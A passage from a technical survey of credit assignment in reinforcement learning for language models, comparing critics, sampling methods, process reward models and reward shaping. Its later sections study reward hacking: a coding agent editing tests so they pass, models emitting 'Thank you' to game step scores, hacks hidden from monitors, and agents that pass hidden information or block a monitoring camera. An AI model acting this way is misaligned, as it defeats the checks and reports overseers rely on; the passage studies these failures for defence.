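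Shen and colleagues provide evidence that an ordinary critic's predictions can change within a response, even when the label at every token is the final reward. In one example, the prediction rose when the response listed 4/5 among the possible values of a sequence, and again when it identified 4/5 as the requested term. In another, it jumped when a calculated value of 0.1622 nearly matched one of the answer options. These are only two examples, and in both the prediction rose when the answer itself appeared. Shen and colleagues didn't compare the changes with success rates from fresh continuations, so the examples don't show that the critic detects an earlier step that makes the answer reachable.

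Their main change was to pretrain the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. Only 5% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% for a policy late in training. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses therefore gets few examples of long, correct solutions. Broader data made the critic more accurate early in training, and the final benchmark average was 80.8 instead of 79.9. But the broader dataset also had five times as many responses, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

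The full method also outperformed a modern version of GRPO, by 80.5 to 76.4 at 35 billion parameters and by 87.3 to 85.1 at 397 billion. Both methods used groups of responses, so GRPO already had a separate baseline for each problem. The gain could plausibly come from better credit within responses. At 35 billion parameters, the method also used the critic to choose which problems to train on. Without that selection, it scored 79.0, which was 2.6 points ahead of GRPO.

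## Other sources of intermediate credit

A critic predicts the value of a half-finished text. Other methods measure that value by finishing the text several times and counting the successes, or use another signal of progress, such as how likely the correct answer has become. Most of these methods don't need a critic, but each has its own drawbacks and can be biased in its own way.

### Sampling fresh continuations

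VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed after finding that PPO's critic ranked steps poorly, keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the critic with samples:

1. Sample a response from the current policy and divide it into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, feed the text so far back into the policy and sample K fresh continuations.
3. Use the average final reward of the continuations as the value at that boundary.
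4. Subtract the value before each step from the value after it, and use the difference as the advantage of every token in the step.

The continuations only estimate value, and the policy doesn't train on them. Their average reward is an unbiased estimate even with K = 1, so the policy update is unbiased too.

The estimates are still noisy with nine continuations, the paper's default. In the running maths example, the restatement has a true advantage of 0, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 under uniform credit. The substitution's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.3 under uniform credit. With one continuation per boundary, the standard deviation for the restatement would be 0.71, higher than under uniform credit.

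Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school-level and competition maths, using 64 attempts per question for every method. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on the competition problems. On the smaller model, accuracy rose as K went from 1 to 3 to 9.

VinePPO's value estimates were within 0.05 of the reference values 70% to 90% of the time. This accuracy must come mostly from points where the outcome was already nearly certain. When the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away.

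Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller one, so it needed only about two thirds and one third of the time, respectively. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a critic for the larger model requires.

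These solutions were short. The number of continuation tokens grows roughly with the square of the response's length, because a longer response has more boundaries and each continuation is longer. With 50 tokens per step, a 500-token response needs about 22,500 continuation tokens, or 45 times its length. A 10,000-token response needs about 9 million, or 900 times its length.

### Measuring one segment

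For agents, each measurement also requires restoring the environment, which can take seconds to minutes. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure only one short segment per task. Their method, ProVer, applies to groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeed:

1. A language model acting as a judge reads the shortest successful attempt and can search the failed ones. It looks for a difficulty that recurs in the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns of the successful attempt that seem to have avoided it.
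2. The system restores the environment immediately before and immediately after this segment, and samples eight continuations from each point. The difference in success rates estimates the segment's advantage.
3. If the difference is positive, ProVer adds it to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise, the GRPO advantage stays as it was.

The judge decides only where to measure, so a poor choice wastes continuations but doesn't directly assign credit. Jung and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in a text simulator, on WebShop, and on question answering with a search tool. These are the average scores over the three tasks:

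| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Continuations at fixed points in successful attempts (SPO-chain) | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| A judge's grades used directly as credit (CriticSearch) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

With the larger model, ProVer generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO. Its training steps took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on question answering, partly because of the judge.

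Choosing the right segment was essential. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7, no better than GRPO. On question answering, 63% of the judge's segments had a positive measured effect, compared with 20% of random ones. Using the larger, more powerful GPT-5.4 as the judge gave an average of 62.4, below the 64.4 with GPT-5.4 mini.

Discarding negative estimates introduces a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment leaves the success probability unchanged at 0.5. With eight continuations at each point, the estimate is positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.1. That is small next to the GRPO advantage of 0.75 for a success in a group with two successes, but more training data won't remove the bias.

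*ProbePO* (2026) saves computation in a similar way. It samples continuations at a few selected boundaries in a response and uses the differences between their values to adjust the credit of the segments in between.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Several attempts at the same task sometimes reach the same environment state, which makes it possible to compare the actions taken there without extra sampling. Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds these shared states and compares the rewards that followed each action. It adds the result to the usual comparison of whole attempts.

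Suppose four of eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same product page. Two select the requested size before buying and succeed, and two buy immediately and fail. The average reward from this page is 0.5, so selecting the size gets a credit of +0.5 and buying immediately gets −0.5. Selecting the size should get this credit even if the attempt wasted several earlier turns.

The comparison requires no critic and no extra attempts, but it works only where states recur. Two attempts can reach the same page with different histories. If only one of them has read the customer's colour preference, their next actions aren't directly comparable. GiGPO also discounts later rewards, by a factor of 0.95 per turn in its published settings, so a success ten turns later counts for about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one. This favours quick solutions over slower ones that are equally likely to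 succeed.

### Process reward models

A process reward model learns to score each step of a response, so developers can pay for labels once and then score new responses cheaply. Zhang regards these models as a form of credit assignment. The models differ in what their labels measure.

Human labellers usually judge whether a step is correct. That label stays valid when the policy changes, but skilled labellers are expensive. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method, instead samples continuations from each step and labels the step by how often they reach the right answer. OmegaPRM needs fewer checks because it uses binary search to find the first step from which continuations fail. For a solution with 64 steps, this takes about 6 checks instead of 64.

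Labels from continuations depend on the model that generated them. In the running example, the success probability after the alternative method is 0.1. If training later teaches the policy to use that method well, the probability might rise to 0.6, but the process reward model would still predict 0.1 until developers collected new labels. VinePPO avoids this problem by sampling again from every new version of the policy.

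A developer also has to decide how to turn scores into rewards. Suppose the model gives the three steps in the example their exact success probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If the training reward is the sum of the scores, the solution earns 2.4, and restating the problem a second time earns another 0.5. PURE, a 2025 method, uses the lowest remaining score instead of the sum, so the restatement earns nothing extra.

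### Rewards that cancel out

Another solution is to reward changes in the score. Let the potential Φ(s) be any function of the current state. Potential-based shaping adds this reward to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition doesn't change which policy is best. For a task that ends, the proof requires the potential at the end to be fixed, usually at zero.

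The next table shows the shaping rewards for the correct solution with γ = 1. The first column of numbers uses the exact success probabilities as the potential. The second uses a potential that is wrong after the restatement, where it is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| Step | Exact potential | Wrong potential |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0 | 0.3 |
| Substitution | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic | −0.9 | −0.9 |
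| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(start), here −0.5, for every response to the prompt. Shaping lowers the average reward of every policy by 0.5 and leaves their ranking unchanged, however wrong the potential is. With the exact potential, adding the final reward of 1 to the last step makes the rewards for the three steps 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which are the true advantages.

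The guarantee covers only the total reward, not how it is divided among steps. If the algorithm credits a step with all the rewards from that step onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) and the step gets R − Φ(s). The potential then acts as a baseline, so its errors do not bias the update. A method can make credit more local by giving each step only its own difference in potential, but then errors in the potential can bias the update. With the wrong potential in the table, restating the problem would earn 0.3 every time, as it did with a faulty critic at λ = 0.

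Some ways of modifying the rewards break the cancellation. In the earlier solution with a mistake and a correction, the changes were −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, for a total of 0.5. If a developer discards negative changes, the total becomes 0.8, while a correct solution without the mistake still gets 0.5, so the model would receive more reward for making a mistake and correcting it than for avoiding it.

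Clipping has a similar effect, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*. In their example, three searches change the potential by +4, −3 and 0, for a total of +1. Clipping each change to between −2 and 2 gives +2, −2 and 0, so the total credit is 0 instead of +1.

Developers sometimes change the total reward deliberately. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) rewards an agent for the increase in a potential when the agent records a useful fact, and transfers part of each reward to the search that found the fact. The transfer leaves the total unchanged, but the method's penalties for repeated searches and badly formatted output change it. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) adjusts the outcome credit by at most 10%. The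 adjustment is never negative for a valid search, so these small amounts accumulate over many attempts.

### Redistributing the final reward

RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, introduced the idea of redistributing a delayed reward. It trains a network to predict the final return from the attempt so far, then gives each step the change in that prediction as its reward. If the predictions are exact, the substitution in the running example receives 0.4 as soon as it appears, so the algorithm doesn't have to carry the credit back from the end.

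Several methods for language models follow this design. SPA-RL, for instance, trains a small network to estimate an agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and rewards each increase. The network adds little computation compared with the language model.

The credits are differences between predictions, so they have the same weaknesses as one-step advantages from a critic. For example, if the network has learned that long attempts usually fail, it may penalise a useful search just for making the attempt longer.

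### How likely the correct answer has become

In many training tasks, the developer knows the correct answer and can measure progress by the probability a language model assigns to it after reading the agent's work so far. Each measurement takes one pass through the model and requires no continuations or step labels.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this signal to train search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model reads the transcript and computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The remaining gap d is the negative of this average plus a small constant, 0.1 in training. The credit for a tool call that changes the gap from d to d′ is

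δ = log(d / d′)

A call that halves the gap receives 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged receives 0. The logarithm gives more weight to progress near the answer. Raising the average log-probability from −0.2 to −0.1 gives 0.41, while raising it from −5.1 to −5.0 gives only 0.02.

The credits for an attempt add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where d₀ is the gap at the start and d_T is the gap after the last call, so redundant searches can't raise the total. But this isn't strictly potential-based shaping, because the potential at the end isn't fixed. An attempt earns more credit if its transcript makes the correct answer likely, even if the agent then answers incorrectly.

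TRACE also spreads credit across turns. A search may return only a list of links, and the decisive evidence may appear when the agent opens one of them. Each call therefore gets a weighted average of its own δ and the next two, with weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. When fewer than two calls remain after the current one, TRACE rescales the weights to add up to 1. In an attempt with many calls, the first δ has a weight of 0.41 in the total and the last has a weight of 1.71, so the total depends on when the agent found the evidence. Tao and colleagues accept this loss of exact cancellation in order to credit earlier searches.

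They trained on synthetic questions that require several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, the scores were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from reinforcement learning in general. TRACE's lead over the best other method was 5.6 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger one, and this lead depended on the settings. With the smaller model, TRACE scored 32.4 when it used the plain change in log-probability. With the longest look-ahead tested, it scored 28.9, which was lower than GRPO.

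An agent can make the correct answer more likely without finding any evidence, for instance by guessing that answer in a query. Wang and colleagues therefore show the scoring model only the question and the documents the agent retrieved. The agent's reasoning and queries can't affect the score unless they lead to different documents. The score may still miss useful evidence, because a document that identifies an intermediate person or place may not immediately make the final answer more likely.

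Their agents can search up to three times. The better of their two versions credits each search with the total change in the potential from that search to the end, without clipping the individual changes. It then normalises the credit against other attempts at the same question, limits it, and removes positive credit from searches that return nothing new. Wang and colleagues note that the signal is no longer potential-based shaping after these operations. They add it to the GRPO advantage with a small weight, so it changes a search token's advantage by at most 0.2.

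This supplies a training signal when all the attempts in a group fail, which GRPO can't do. With the 3-billion-parameter model, 97.8% of such groups had some non-zero credit. That model averaged 38.2% exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for GRPO, the best of the other methods tested. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6%, compared with 37.8% for GRPO and 41.1% for GiGPO.

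More signal didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues applied the credit only to the search query and not to the reasoning before it, 98% of groups in which every attempt failed had a signal, but the smaller model's score fell to 35.3%, below GRPO's. The effect on behaviour also varied with model size. The smaller model repeated a query in 25% of attempts, compared with 42% under GRPO, but the larger model did so in 8.4%, compared with 0.7% under GRPO.

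### Hindsight from a language model

A language model can also assign credit after reading how an attempt ended. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*, which came close to the true advantages in a small corridor world, calls its method RICL. When the model's written advice changes the policy's action probabilities from π to π′, the estimated advantage is

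A(s, a) = β log( π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ) + c(s)

where β is a scale and c(s) is the same for every action in that state. If the advice doubles an action's probability, the first term is 0.69β.

The paper supports this formula with a theorem that, for any two policies, the formula gives the advantage under some reward function. This guarantee is weak because that reward function need not be the one for the actual task, so the theorem would hold even if the advice were harmful. The evidence that RICL estimates the right quantity comes from the corridor experiment.

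The method trains a policy by moving it towards the probabilities it produced with the advice. On four instruction-following tasks in a simulated grid, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way needed about a tenth as many environment steps as a model of the same size trained with PPO. The comparison is confounded because the PPO run used a different family of models, RICL's advice came from the larger GPT-4o mini, and a second stage of RICL's training used the real rewards. The step count also excludes the compute used to generate advice for every state. The method currently needs a short list of possible actions to compute c(s), so it can't handle actions made of long free text.

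### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains a policy towards better probabilities in the states it visits, but these come from a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. A common signal for the token aₜ is

log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(aₜ | sₜ)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5, the signal is +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1. A single pass of the teacher over the finished response gives every token its own signal, without continuations or a final reward.

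This signal measures agreement with the teacher, not what contributed to the outcome. A teacher that rarely restates problems would discourage the restatement in the running example, even though the restatement has no effect on success. If the teacher and the student share a misconception, the signal won't discourage the resulting error. Zhang's survey accordingly places skill distillation next to credit assignment, among techniques that supply a related signal without estimating what was responsible for the outcome. Distillation by itself only teaches the student to imitate the teacher, but it can still be the more useful method when a good teacher exists.

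### How comparable the results are

A fair test would give each method the same total computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues came close by comparing the training time of VinePPO and PPO on the same hardware, though only with short maths solutions. Jung and colleagues gave GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used for its measurements, but didn't count the judge's computation. TRACE and the method of Wang and colleagues add only scoring passes, but they use the text of the correct answer as a guide during the attempt, while GRPO uses it only to check the result. Their gains may come partly from this extra information.

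According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better used for many attempts with uniform credit or for fewer attempts with more precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer. This is plausible because uniform credit gets noisier with length, but the compute needed for continuations grows faster than the length of the response.

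Few papers measure how much results vary between training runs. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment and found repeated training in only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents. The TRACE ablations are single runs, and Wang and colleagues report no repeats. Jung and colleagues give margins of error from three evaluation runs but don't describe these as separate training runs. Wang and colleagues' method beat the best alternative that they ran themselves by 1.0 point with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger one. For comparison, the two Dr. GRPO runs on school-level maths described earlier differed by 1.5 points.

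The paper that introduced GiGPO reports gains over GRPO on household and shopping tasks. Three other teams (Jung et al., Tao et al. and Wang et al.) each ran GiGPO as a baseline with two model sizes, and its average score beat GRPO's in only two of the six comparisons. It still scored higher than GRPO on the household tasks with both of Jung et al.'s models, by 85.8 to 84.1 and 97.0 to 93.8. These teams may have tuned GiGPO less carefully than its inventors did, and open-ended searches may offer fewer repeated states to compare. Zhang concludes that methods can't be validly ranked across papers because the models, data, budgets and scoring differ.

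## When estimation errors lead to reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that training maximises. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

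J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the opposite. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom can't produce such a reversal, but only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may also choose at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

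By this standard, almost every reward used to train language models is hackable. But a reward meets the definition if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from one to the other. Errors in value and credit estimates could affect whether that move happens, because they affect the direction of training.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and earns 1 if the tests pass. In some attempts it edits the test file so that the tests can't fail. Training could make these edits more common in three ways:

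- **Flawed reward:** The grader runs the edited tests, so editing earns 1.
- **Biased estimate:** The grader restores the original tests, so editing earns nothing. But the critic has learned to expect success whenever the program output shows passing tests, and its prediction rises after an edit.
- **Noise:** Editing affects neither the reward nor the critic, but by chance the successful attempts in a few batches contain more edits than the failed ones.

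The edits look the same in all three cases, but other measurements should differ:

| | Flawed reward | Biased estimate | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward as edits spread | Rises | Stays flat or falls | No consistent change |
| Effect of larger batches | Edits still spread | Edits still spread | Edits spread less |
| Effect of exact advantages | Edits still spread | Edits stop spreading | Edits stop spreading |
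| Repeated training runs | Similar results | Similar results | Results vary |

The most direct way to tell a flawed reward from a biased estimate is to restore the state just before an edit and run many attempts with and without the edit. If editing raises the measured reward, the reward is flawed. If it doesn't, but the training algorithm still gives editing a positive advantage on average, the advantage estimate is biased. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4 takes about 200 attempts with the edit and 200 without.

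The routes can also combine. Chance might make a rare edit common enough for a flawed reward to reinforce it reliably.

### From a wrong value to a hack

The argument that value errors produce reward hacking needs five premises:

1. The critic's predictions are wrong for some texts.
2. The errors favour the unwanted action over its alternatives.
3. The policy update uses the wrong predictions.
4. The errors last long enough to change the policy.
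5. The new behaviour raises the measured reward.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the second is harder to establish. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a critic ranked candidate next steps about as well as random choice, but errors with no consistent direction don't favour hacks over anything else. The argument holds only if the critic overrates one kind of text, as in the case of the passing tests.

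The third premise depends on λ. Suppose editing the tests wastes time and lowers the true probability of success from 0.5 to 0.4. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the edit but predicts 0.8 at every point after it. If n tokens remain after the edit, generalized advantage estimation gives the edit an average advantage of

(1 − λⁿ) × 0.8 + λⁿ × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 − 0.4λⁿ

At λ = 1, the estimated advantage equals the true advantage, −0.1. At λ = 0.95 it is positive when six or more tokens remain, and at λ = 0.9998 it is positive when more than about 1,440 remain. A developer can therefore remove this incentive by setting λ = 1, but this makes the updates noisier.

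The fourth premise is doubtful if the critic trains on final rewards, because every attempt with an edit then provides evidence against the high prediction. If the critic stores its values in a table and uses a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction after an edit falls on average from 0.8 to below 0.5 in 14 such attempts, and from then on even λ = 0 discourages editing. A network may need far more data, or may never separate edited tests from unedited ones if the texts look alike. Still, the more the policy edits, the more the critic learns about editing. More editing doesn't correct a flawed reward in this way, because each new edit is rewarded too.

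The fifth premise is false in this example. The measured reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as edits spread, so this is failed training rather than reward hacking. In the PPO collapse that Yuan and colleagues traced to a badly initialised critic, scores also fell, and responses became shorter. An estimation error can cause reward hacking in the strict sense only if it becomes part of the quantity that training maximises.

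### Adding up step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report what seems to be such a case in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps and used its scores as rewards. The usual return is the sum of all scores from the current step onwards. They argue that this summation is the main cause of reward hacking with such models, and their method, PURE, uses the minimum of those scores instead.

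The next table uses their example of a nine-step response. In the first three steps, which they call thinking, the model sets out an approach. The other six carry it out and contain several errors, which received negative scores. The credits leave out the baseline.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Weighted score | Credit in PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
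| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training encourages the three thinking steps and discourages all six solution steps, including the two with high scores, so the model learns to think about problems without solving them. PURE discourages every step of the failed response, most of all step 5, the first wrong one.

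PURE defines the return in terms of the worst step, the one with the lowest score. Up to and including that step, the return is the lowest score. After it, the return is zero, because later steps can't change the minimum. To get this from existing software, Cheng and colleagues leave the summation in place and change the scores that go into it:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

Low scores get the most weight, and a smaller temperature T concentrates the weight further. As T approaches zero, every transformed score except the worst becomes zero, so the ordinary sum equals the minimum. The table uses T = 1 for illustration, but the training runs used T = 0.1. At T = 0.1, the first five steps of the example each get about −0.66, the next two −0.58, and the last two almost zero.

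A minimum also stays within the range of a single score, whereas padding a response with extra high-scoring steps keeps raising a sum.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. They used step scores alone, verified final answers alone, or step scores plus verified answers for a random tenth of the problems.

Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25 for the 7-billion-parameter maths model, even with the 10% of verified answers. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum score was stable for more than 200 steps, and it reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many steps as training on verified answers alone.

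But using the minimum only delayed the hacking. With step scores alone, the step rewards climbed at training step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Hacking occurred in every experiment that relied only on step scores. Adding verified answers prevented it and gave the best results. The same model averaged 53.3 with both, compared with 49.3 with step scores alone and 48.3 with verified answers alone.

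These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline. For this model, nearly all of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where it scored 82.5 and the other two each scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0. The evidence that verified answers stopped the hacking is stronger than the evidence that they improved the model's maths.

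The team observed three kinds of hacking:

- The model thought about the problem but didn't solve it. This came from the summed scores.
- The model wrote its whole response as one enormous step. This came from an unsuitable baseline.
- The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these responses high scores.

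A separate run with doubled step rewards and the 10% of verified answers collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some very long and repetitive responses had started to reach the right answer, so the answer checker gave them full reward. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. Giving such responses zero reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. The timing supports their explanation, but because the fix helped little, the collapse may have had another cause.

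### The sum or the scores?

The nine-step example shows that the sum is only part of the problem. If the model stops after the three thinking steps, their scores don't change, because they don't depend on what follows. The sum rises from 2.54 for the whole response to 2.71, while the minimum rises from −0.70 to 0.75. PURE uses the minimum, so it favours stopping by a much wider margin than the sum does.

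PURE avoids this hack at first because it discourages the thinking steps whenever the attempted solution fails. But it doesn't penalise stopping, and very short responses score well if the policy tries them, as it eventually did with "Thank you". Both the summing and the step scores contribute to the problem, because summing the scores encourages padding and the step scores reward unfinished work.

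Neither fault is an error in estimating values. A perfect critic for the summed scores would correctly predict that another high-scoring thinking step raises the return. Cheng and colleagues describe taking the minimum as a form of credit assignment, but it changes what the policy maximises, whereas adjusting λ or improving the critic changes only how accurately training optimises a given objective. When they tested PURE with four advantage estimators, one of which used a critic, performance was similar for the first 150 steps, and the choice between sum and minimum mattered far more than the choice of estimator.

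Rewards based on verified answers correct the fault in the step scores because an empty response earns none. One likely reason they didn't fix the summed version is that a reward of at most 1 on a tenth of the problems can't offset several points from padding.

### Objectives that the estimator creates

The single enormous step has a different cause. Cheng and colleagues first tried a baseline that subtracts the other responses' average score per step from each step of the response. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have transformed scores that add up to 0.5. The first token gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if the response has one step, but 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5 if it has ten.

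A valid baseline can't depend on the action, but this one depends on how many steps the model goes on to write. The scores don't favour fewer steps, so the preference for fewer steps comes entirely from the estimator. The team removed it by subtracting the same number from every token's return, however many steps follow.

Leaving truncated responses out of training, as in the *EasyPPO* and Skywork experiments, has a similar effect. A policy can then raise its average reward on finished responses while earning less reward overall, so that average is a hackable proxy by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though no one chose it as a reward. GRPO's division by length also changes the objective in this way.

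These are the clearest cases of reward hacking caused by estimation, and none of them requires an inaccurate or unstable critic. They occur because the update follows an objective that consistently differs from the one the developer intended.

### Opposite rankings from wrong predictions

Even with a correct reward, a wrong prediction of what happens next can reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this for agents that train in an approximate model of their environment. It defines a value inversion as a pair of policies that two value functions rank in opposite orders:

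J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Here J is the average return of a whole policy, not a critic's prediction for one text.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time if it answers immediately. If it searches first, it succeeds 70% of the time after a useful page and 30% after a poor one. On the real web, three quarters of searches return a useful page, but in a simulation used for training, only one quarter do. Searching first therefore succeeds 60% of the time on the real web and 40% in the simulation. The reward is the same in both, but training in the simulation teaches the agent not to search.

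The paper proves that such inversions are almost unavoidable. If two value functions each distinguish between some policies and don't rank all policies identically, then any set of possible policies that contains a continuous region, however small, contains an inversion. The proof compares the gradients of the two functions. If some small change to the policy raises one function and lowers the other, the policies before and after that change form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere, the two functions must rank all policies identically. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the inversion it guarantees may be tiny.

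To bound the larger inversions, let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any one action, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. No inversion can exceed ε in both value functions if this horizon is at most

H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

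For ε = 1, H is 11 steps when δ is 0.01, and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The result is relevant when language-model agents train with simulated websites or customers. It doesn't apply directly to a critic for plain text, where appending a token has a known effect. The paper also proves that changing the reward function in the real environment could reverse the ranking of the same two policies. An agent's choices alone therefore can't show whether a wrong reward or a wrong prediction led to them, so the test with restored states has to measure the reward itself.

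### Better credit can teach a hack faster

Suppose the grader does run the edited tests. The coding agent edits them in 5% of its attempts and always earns a reward of 1 for doing so, while its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The value before the choice is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the edit has a true advantage of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. This is the largest advantage in the task, and an exact critic would assign it to the edit.

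More accurate credit assignment speeds up the learning of whatever the reward favours, including hacks. Without the noise that comes from giving every step equal credit, a model can learn to edit the tests after fewer attempts. A method such as ProVer, which looks for the segment that separates a success from failures, might identify the edit precisely.

PURE hints at this, since its models trained with step scores learned quickly and later learned to exploit the scores. But training on verified answers, which was slower, didn't have the same loophole, so comparing the two isn't a clean test.

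Accurate credit could also help developers find a hack, because a jump in value from 0.24 to 1 at a single action shows a reviewer where to look. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising hacks flagged by an automated monitor can teach a model to hack in ways that the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, instead confines the weight updates from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

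### Withholding credit from later steps

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which deliberately makes credit assignment less complete. It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

In one of their experiments, the model writes tests for a programming task in the first turn and code in the second, and the reward depends on whether the code passes those tests. Suppose the model writes strict and trivial tests equally often, and its code passes the strict ones 40% of the time and the trivial ones every time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also counts towards the first turn, so trivial tests get an advantage of +0.3.

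MONA trains each turn only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that turn:

credit for turn t = rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, without seeing the actual result. If it rates strict tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, trivial tests get an advantage of −0.35, even if the agent later passes them.

This differs from training with a critic at λ = 0, where the critic learns from final rewards. That critic would come to predict 1 after trivial tests and pass that credit back to the first turn. MONA prevents this because the overseer's approval doesn't depend on how the attempt ends.

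Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on loan decisions, where one step could pass hidden information to the next, and in a grid world, where an agent could block a camera that monitored it. In all three settings, ordinary reinforcement learning led to a multi-step hack, which MONA avoided.

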